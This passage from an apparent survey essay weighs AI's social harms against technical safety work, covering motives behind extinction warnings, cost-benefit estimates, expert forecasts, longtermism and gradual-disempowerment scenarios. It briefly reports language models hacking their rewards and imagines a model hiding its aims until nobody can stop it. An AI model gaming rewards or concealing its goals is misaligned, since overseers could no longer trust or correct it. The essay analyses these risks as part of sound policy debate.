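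However, warnings of extinction are unlikely to attract investors. *Slow the AI race?* (AFP, 2026) reports that optimism about AI had been the main reason for the stock market's gains over the previous year, and Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the alarm. Technology leaders also disagreed publicly about slowing down (Gonzalez, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, 2026; ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Their disagreement shows that the industry has no single interest for the warnings to serve. The warnings could still be self-interested, because a pause could protect the leading companies from competitors who are catching up.

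The argument can also be made to fit almost any outcome. Gebru told Duran that companies exaggerated the danger because of their coming share sales, and also that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to go through with them. Both could be true of different companies or in different months. But if selling shares and not selling them both count as evidence of a self-serving motive, neither does much to test whether companies have one.

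David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, makes the same accusation from the other side of politics. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on a public television programme available from TPT that Sacks accuses companies like Anthropic of using gloomy claims to promote their models and raise money. Despite this shared suspicion, Gebru wants governments to hold AI companies liable, while Sacks has generally wanted to regulate them less.

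Ramkumar also pointed out that Coxon had left Anthropic and had no obvious stake in regulation. Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak more freely. Stuart Russell, whom Price cites, is a computer science professor at Berkeley. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should make it a crime to create superintelligence, as it is to build a nuclear bomb. Such a law would forbid what the largest AI companies are trying to do. Ball suspects that the industry has trained everyone else to accept its story. That is possible, but it would be an objection to these people's judgment rather than their motives.

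A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do. A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have no other evidence, which is partly the case with AI because companies keep much of the evidence private. The industry's interest in warning about AI is therefore a good reason to demand independent testing, but it is weak grounds for disbelieving the warning.

Lennard's claim is narrower and easier to defend. She declines to guess what the executives believe and says only that their warnings are convenient for them, and convenient warnings can still be true. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to test the separate question of whether such warnings draw attention away from social harms.

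### The ideas behind general AI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think ideology matters as well as money. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task, to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will let people overcome their biological limits and build an enormous future civilisation. Torres explains in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they invented the acronym because the same people, such as Nick Bostrom, kept turning up in several movements, and tracing each connection separately became unmanageable. Gebru was mainly interested in eugenics. The paper argues that the movements inherited from eugenics a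 habit of ranking people by intelligence and an ambition to improve the species, and that these attitudes still shape what companies build and whom it harms.

An idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias. Hinton's fears rest on what neural networks can do, so they are no less plausible just because some people who share them believe in colonising the galaxy. The history is more useful for explaining why a small group of people came to see general AI as inevitable, and why they consulted so few others before trying to build it.

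The paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for one task against a description of that task, but a system intended to do everything has no such description, so nobody can say when testing is complete. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined purposes. METR similarly complained that Anthropic's tests could not confidently rule out misalignment, though it does not draw the same conclusion. The argument would apply more strongly to a powerful system than to a weak one. Gebru prefers the work of small organisations such as Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which develops language revitalisation tools on its own small computing cluster. But a company that expects to earn billions from a general model is unlikely to accept that alternative.

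### Why the disadvantaged should not wait

Dutch tax officials spent years wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The software that helped choose whom to investigate treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials demanded large repayments, and many families fell into debt or lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The parents had little money or influence to begin with. Gebru suspects that billionaires worry about extinction because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them.

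Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody worse off. One way to express it is to add up the square roots of people's well-being. Raising someone from 20 to 30 then adds about 1.0 to the total (√30 − √20), while raising someone from 80 to 90 adds about 0.5 (√90 − √80). The same improvement counts for nearly twice as much when it goes to the worse-off person. Prioritarianism therefore gives a reason to help families like the Dutch ones before making comfortable people slightly safer.

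But extinction would kill the poor as well, and in a smaller catastrophe they would be least able to protect themselves. If Hubinger is right about the next decade, most of the future victims are already alive, and many are disadvantaged children. Prioritarianism doesn't give people less weight when they are harmed later. Doubling the weight of one benefit also makes little difference if the other is thousands of times larger. So as a reason to spend the next dollar on social harms, the argument still depends on the danger of extinction being small or hard to reduce.

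A different version of the argument doesn't depend on this. The Dutch state wronged those parents and owed them compensation, even if the money could have done more good elsewhere. Someone who crashes into a neighbour's car still has to pay for the repair, even if they would rather give the money to a hospital. Similarly, a company that profits from a harmful system has a duty to the people it harms, and it can't fulfil that duty by funding research on superintelligence.

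### Regulation or refusal

People who put social harms first disagree about whether AI can be made acceptable. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, favours reform. He warns in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026) that "tech oligarchs" may be promoting talk of extinction to market their products and keep out competitors. But he sees many good uses for AI, would welcome a global agreement to slow its development, and wants New Zealand to set up an institute to deal with existing, emerging and existential harms.

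In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) reject this kind of compromise. They call it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge the harms while leaving room for responsible use. They say users wrongly take their criticism of systems and companies as an accusation of being bad people. They accept that people have real needs, such as affordable health advice, but deny that a need proves a chatbot can meet it. They also ask how users who claim to check everything carefully could know that they are safe, which is a fair question because the consultants whom GPT-4 misled were skilled professionals.

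Their remedy is to stop treating "AI" as one thing. Software that turns scanned pages into text is useful to journalists and existed long before chatbots, so its value does not justify a chatbot that can do the same job. They suggest that people ask what need they are trying to meet, whether there is another way to meet it, and which of their values are at stake.

Refusal depends more on doubting AI's abilities than reform does, because a tool's benefits have to be small for its harms to outweigh them in every case. Evidence contradicts this for some uses, such as the assistant that helped inexperienced customer-support agents solve more problems per hour. Bender and Muldowney could reply that supporting the companies involved is wrong even when their products work. But their advice to distinguish between the technologies called "AI" makes a blanket refusal harder to defend, because it implies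 that critics should also judge each use separately.

Refusers can also be hard on potential allies. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna criticised Senator Bernie Sanders in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* for hosting a panel on the existential threat of AI, which they described as part of his "descent into doomerism". Sanders has spent his career campaigning against inequality, and a reformer would more likely have asked him to hold another panel on wages and surveillance.

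Refusing to use AI does little to protect most of the people in this section. Robert Williams never chose to use face recognition, and the Dutch parents did not choose the software that helped select them for investigation. They needed courts and legislatures to restrain the institutions that chose to use these systems.

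## The case for putting technical safety first

People who put technical safety first think governments and donors should give great weight to whether a harm can be remedied when deciding what to fund. Detroit could pay Robert Williams for his wrongful arrest and change how its police used face recognition, but nobody could compensate victims or correct mistakes after human extinction. These people also argue that extinction would have more victims than any other harm, that few people work on preventing it, and that engineers need safety methods before anyone builds the systems that require them.

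Irreversibility matters because people usually make technology safe by learning from its failures. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and airlines then changed their planes and procedures. Nobody could investigate a failure that killed everyone, and after a permanent loss of control, people might be unable to act on what they learned. This argument is weaker if small failures come first. Developers were able to learn from the break-in at Hugging Face and Claude's four incidents while the damage was still limited, but they would get no such warning from a model that hid its aims until nobody could stop it.

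### Neglect and lead time

The argument from neglect relies on diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field can choose the most promising problems, leaving less promising ones for those who come later. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, the good done by the next dollar is inversely proportional to what the field already spends. An extra dollar then does ten times as much good in a field that spends $100 million a year as in an equally important one that spends $1 billion.

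In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on preventing an AI catastrophe. They also explain why the first measures taken reduce risk the most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point. The same is probably true of better training and better monitoring of AI models.

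Neglect alone is weak evidence that a field should come first, since a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. How small technical safety looks also depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it could be counted as safety work or as product development. Neglect can also be a reason to work on social harms, as when a welfare office uses software that no outsider has audited.

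Starting early matters because safety methods can take decades to develop. Computer scientists defined differential privacy in 2006, but Google did not release VaultGemma, a language model trained with it, until 2025, and that model still lagged years behind ordinary ones. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so there may be much less time to learn how to control more capable successors.

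In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to slow down to exist before anyone needed it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

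An early start can be wasted if researchers prepare for the wrong kind of system. The 2016 list of problems has held up well, since language models do hack their rewards and produce more work than people can check. But ten years of research have not solved either problem.

### How many lives a small cut in risk would save

The simplest calculation counts only people who are already alive. If some work lowers the probability of extinction by Δ, and N people are alive, then

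expected lives saved = Δ × N

There are about 8.2 billion people, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points (Δ = 0.001) saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. This is an average, since the work has a 99.9% chance of making no difference and a 0.1% chance of saving everybody.

American agencies put a dollar value on saving lives using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. A value of $10 million means that people would pay $1,000 on average to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. For 340 million Americans, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth 340 million × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 each. A reduction a million times smaller would save about eight lives worldwide in expectation and be worth $3.4 million to Americans, which might pay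 a small research team for a year or two.

The dispute therefore depends on how much the work lowers the risk, which nobody can observe. One way to estimate it is to multiply the probabilities of each step. Suppose there is a 5% chance that misaligned AI will cause extinction if nobody does the work, a 20% chance that the work finds a method that would prevent this, a 20% chance that nobody else would have found the method in time, and a 50% chance that developers use it. Multiplying these shows that the work cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A sceptic who thinks each figure is ten times too high gets a cut 10,000 times smaller, which saves 820 lives in expectation. Two people can therefore accept the same reasoning and still disagree about whether to fund the work.

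### What cost-benefit analysis recommends

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to American policy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their probabilities for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3%, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if it stays constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

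Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures against all three dangers, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so the package would save at least 181,500 Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years, so they discount the benefit by 7% a year to $646 billion. That still exceeds the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

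Most of these assumptions are cautious, but the crucial one, the 0.1-point cut in risk, has little support. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that might be ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. Also, at most $10 billion of the package goes to AI, while most of the money goes to pandemic defences. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. Someone could reasonably think that AI safety research achieves this much, but the favourable result for the whole package does not prove it.

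Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works out how much a purely selfish population should spend. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, s, satisfies

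s / (1 − s) = η × δ × L

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and L is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million, L is about 180 years of average American consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

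For his main estimate, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, that money can eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The answer is much higher than 1.8%, and it changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Best annual spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
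| Money can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5 |

Jones also varied the assumptions at random ten million times. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. For example, the best amount would be zero if spending were five times less effective than in the main estimate.

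Nobody has data on how much risk a given sum would remove, so Jones had to choose a range. He assumed that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, and the 8.1% depends heavily on that range. Spending 8.1% of GDP would also mean spending more than $2 trillion a year, far more than the existing researchers could use. His results are better evidence that the right amount could be large than that it is 8%.

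In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should spend significantly more, but doubts that people value survival as Jones assumes. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilisation. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on asteroid defence and has cut the chance that an asteroid wipes out its population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. This saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, so Americans have in effect paid $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. Perhaps they care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. They may also find such small probabilities hard to grasp, or hope that other countries will pay. Only the first explanation would be a reason to spend less, and a 2023 survey is some evidence against it, since 60% of Americans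 called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA. Free-riding could be worse with AI, because if one country restrains its AI companies, another can benefit from the lower risk and also take their customers.

### How likely and how soon

The best-known survey covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Jones reports that their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

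A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", who have good records of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June. It asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is a much lower bar than extinction. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves before 2030:

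| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case, it matches or outperforms the best people at mental and physical tasks.

Forecasts of when such systems will arrive differ by decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as they do. If that agreement comes, the median expert expects it in 2050.

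By contrast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and relied mainly on METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, but stressed how uncertain this was.

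The same group's earlier forecasts missed in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in one of their methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Three months later they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but such large changes within a year suggest that nobody should rely much on the latest date.

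The wider panel seems to have underestimated progress on at least one test. In the spring survey, the median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Claude Mythos had reached 3.1 hours. The experts also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

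Estimates of extinction risk are weaker still, because nobody can check them against past extinctions. Forecasters who do well on questions that resolve within a year may not do well on an unprecedented event. The answers also depend on whom surveyors ask and how. Publishing machine learning research doesn't make someone an expert on societal collapse, and people who fear AI may be more willing to respond. Shulman and Thornley mention that AI researchers' answers changed implausibly when questions in an earlier survey were slightly reworded. In its question about general intelligence, LEAP asks panellists to predict what other panellists will think, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error involving this kind of question in an earlier LEAP report, *Introducing LEAP*.

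Discussion does not reliably make the estimates converge. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters worked in teams and could win prizes for accuracy, but they failed to agree about the danger from AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The estimates still show that many informed people do not consider the risk negligible, but they do not show how much a particular research programme would reduce it.

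### What longtermism adds

These calculations do not depend on counting people who have not been born. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Their argument depends on how many people might live then. According to Thornley's *Summary* (2022), humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. Nick Bostrom's "conservative" estimate is that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, or 10^16 lives of 100 years each. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10^−8) would save 100 million lives in expectation.

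Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think governments should not use this argument because it could also justify policies that voters would not accept, such as taxing people heavily to build underground colonies, or cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. They think following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it already justifies the most effective measures.

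In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists also get the mathematics wrong. Humanity can live through Bostrom's billion years only if it survives ten million centuries in a row. To have even a 10^−8 chance of doing so, it would have to keep existential risk below about two in a million in every century, and many longtermists put the current risk at 15 to 20% per century. Bostrom's apparently tiny cut in risk therefore requires future generations to lower the risk enormously, which nobody alive today can do for them.

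Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model. Suppose every century of human life has value v and ends in extinction with probability r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

At r = 20%, this is only 4v. If some work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, it raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If people survive, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v / r. The value of the work is the product, f × r × v / r = f × v. This doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk gives the work more to prevent but leaves less of a future to save. Even removing this century's entire risk is worth no more than one century of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

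The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, if the risk falls permanently after a dangerous period. The values are in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
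| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that humanity faces only a short period of high risk, because future technology will probably be more dangerous than today's and there is little evidence that people will become much wiser about using it. If the risk lasts, reducing it now is less valuable. Someone with a 20% chance of dying each day should spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do this weekend.

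AI may be an exception. A reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes ongoing dangers, such as nuclear war, from the danger of a single transition. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears, but if people survive that, the danger may not return, and a benevolent system could protect them from other threats. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too difficult to address in the same paper, although it is the one that matters most for AI safety. The reply puts the chance of lasting safety at 5 to 10%, which its author concedes is a subjective judgement.

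Uncertainty about extinction risk also strengthens the longtermist case. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, but if it is 0.01% a year, the chance is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should estimate the chance of survival at about 18%. Even a modest chance that the annual risk is low therefore makes humanity's expected future long.

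Longtermism therefore strengthens the case for technical safety if AI poses a brief danger followed by a safe period, but adds much less if danger is permanent. Longtermism is also concerned with more than extinction. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that many longtermists now pay more attention to other ways AI could permanently damage the future, possibly because alignment looks more promising than it did and American politics looks less promising.

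### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

If 10^16 lives are at stake, a project with a one in ten billion chance of saving them saves a million lives in expectation, which is more than a project certain to save 900,000. A donor who reasoned this way would have to abandon every ordinary cause and fund whoever described the largest future, however thin the evidence. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and many consider it proof that something is wrong with multiplying enormous values by tiny probabilities.

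Counting only people alive today avoids most of the problem, since no project can then save more than 8.2 billion lives. A one-in-ten-billion chance of saving them all is worth less than one life. Ignoring small probabilities altogether would also be a mistake. Someone who ignored every risk below one in a million could ignore 10,000 separate risks that together had about a 1% chance of killing them.

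Safety work might also make things worse. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection. Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, so some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it. A better-aligned model might similarly lead a company to build a more powerful one sooner. Suppose some work has a 55% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. It would save 820,000 lives in expectation, compared with 8.2 million if it were certain to cut the risk. If the chances were even, it would save none in expectation.

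Greaves and MacAskill discuss this difficulty as "cluelessness". One response is to fund research into which actions help first, though someone eventually has to act on the results. Remedies for social harms also have unpredictable long-term effects, but a city can see within a few years whether wrongful arrests have fallen and change its policy if they have not.

### Rights and the worst-off

Adding up lives ignores how a loss is distributed. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points gives each person a slightly better chance of survival, whereas a Dutch family that loses its home suffers a large and certain harm. Some philosophers think that no number of small benefits can outweigh such a loss to one person. Defenders of safety work reply that extinction would kill everyone, so the loss that safety work guards against is large for each person, though unlikely. The two sides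 disagree about whether to compare people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen or their losses afterwards.

Rights limit what a government may do even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms. It may not imprison innocent people to make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. But people also have rights against the companies that create the danger. When Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", part of his complaint was that most of the people at risk had never agreed to it.

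Money is a poor measure for comparing lives across countries, because the value of a statistical life rises with income. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as high as American ones, and in a poor country the same life would count for much less. Counting lives saved avoids this problem. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price $10 billion would save 2 million people, although the cost per life would probably rise with so much spending. To do as well, $10 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.024 percentage points. This is about 16 times the cut needed to pass Shulman and Thornley's test, so a programme can pass a government's cost-benefit analysis and still be a relatively poor way to save lives.

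If the worst-off receive extra weight, the safety programme must cut the risk by even more to match the nets. If everyone saved by the nets belongs to the poorest tenth of humanity, and the lives of that tenth count double, the required cut is about 0.044 points. But however much weight the poorest tenth receives, the required cut never exceeds 0.24 points, ten times the original figure, because extinction would kill the poorest people too.

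Malaria is not a social harm of AI, and nobody has a comparable figure for the cost of preventing a wrongful arrest or a false accusation of fraud. Some remedies for these harms hardly compete with safety research. Detroit's rule against arresting people on a face-recognition match alone uses no research money, so even someone who thinks extinction is likely has no reason to oppose it.

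## The case for treating the two as one problem

People can support both Detroit's arrest rule and research on misalignment, and some writers think it is a mistake to set social harms against technical safety at all. Some say the usual labels exaggerate the difference between the two. Others argue that social harms could add up to an existential catastrophe, so preventing the smaller harms would help prevent the larger one. A more modest proposal is that people who disagree about which matters more can still support the same measures.

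### Four questions in place of two labels

Häggström wanted to drop "near-term" and "long-term" because extreme risks might arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already objected that the two words run four separate questions together:

- Capabilities: does the research concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
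- Certainty: are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does it cover effects of every size or only very large ones?

Each question has a range of answers, and some combinations of answers fit neither label. Flock's cameras, for example, use current technology and have well-documented effects. But if people grow used to a camera recording every journey, they may expect less privacy for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected the long-term effects of current systems because the subject belongs to neither camp.

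The labels also lead people to argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which most experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the danger yet, which a survey about dates could not settle.

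Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add that a two-camp picture leaves out many people, including security specialists, open-source developers and those who want AI to advance faster. But they also find that safety researchers generally expect people will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while ethics researchers mostly think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Better labels would help the two groups identify these disagreements but wouldn't resolve them.

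In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest comparing AI risks as companies compare very different dangers, by charting the likelihood and impact of each. A chemical company can use such a chart to prepare for both a spill next month and the eventual failure of its whole business model. For AI, they tentatively rate extinction as unlikely but extremely harmful, and discrimination as almost certain but less harmful overall. People could then argue about the ratings instead of each other's motives. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as Emily Bender would agree to this. Someone who regards talk of extinction as a tactic will not want it on the chart, because including it treats it as a serious possibility.

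### Smaller harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risk, the familiar scenario of a sudden disaster involving one superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms build up and interact. Each harm weakens society a little, until a shock that people would once have survived causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission does little damage by itself.

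Her example is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries busy with their own emergencies fail to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

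Harms that look manageable one at a time can be dangerous together. Suppose a country recovers from a crisis unless its courts, press and elections all fail at once, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If AI doubles each chance to 20%, the combined chance rises eightfold, to 0.8%. It rises further if one failure makes another more likely, as when a government that controls the press finds it easier to rig a vote. If the three always failed together, the chance would be 20%.

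One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but economies recovered and scientists in several countries produced vaccines within a year, so it does little to show that the world could not recover. She presents the 2040 story as a thought experiment and wants researchers to test the idea with simulations.

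Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that insist on using people will lose to those that don't. Governments and companies will then have less and less reason to care what people want. The economy might grow quickly throughout, which would make the change harder to notice.

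The public could end up with no say over its future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument connects social harms to existential risk, but it also implies that solving the technical problems would not remove this danger.

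### From surveillance and job loss to lost control

Most of the steps in the following sequence come from Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh describes similar ones:

1. Employers replace many workers with AI, so wages shrink, and so do the taxes that workers pay.
2. The government comes to rely on taxing AI companies instead, which gives it less reason to listen to the public.
3. Police use AI surveillance to find the organisers of protests early, and other people keep their opinions to themselves.
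4. Elections still take place, but voters can no longer make the winners act on their wishes.
5. Machines do the work of soldiers and officials, so strikes, protests and refusals to obey cannot force the government to change.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart of part of this sequence, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford basic necessities. The flowchart makes the argument easier to follow but adds no evidence for it.

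The evidence is strongest for surveillance. American police have searched licence-plate records in connection with protests. Kasirzadeh also cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups in Poland. Neither case depended on AI, but both show that elected governments sometimes spy on their critics. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This shows that AI can weaken protest, but not that it can weaken elections, since China does not hold competitive national ones.

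Some evidence also suggests that people who feel watched censor themselves. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by nearly 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the American government's mass surveillance in June 2013. Kasirzadeh cites qualitative research that documented self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe. These findings support the claim that surveillance silences some people, but they do not measure how much this changes an election.

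The steps that begin with job loss have weaker support. Payroll records suggest that AI has reduced hiring into some entry-level office jobs, but overall employment has not fallen. In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes still provided more than four fifths of American federal revenue. No government yet depends on taxes from AI companies, so Kulveit and colleagues rely on a comparison with states that depend on oil. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes those states less democratic. Michael Ross concluded in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that it does, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no such effect in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which used records going back to 1800. Norway was a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one, so dependence on citizens' taxes cannot be the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

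Job loss does affect how people vote. Massimo Anelli and colleagues (2021) found that workers in western Europe who were more vulnerable to replacement by industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. But these workers were using their votes to protest, so the finding doesn't show that votes lose their effect, which the sequence requires.

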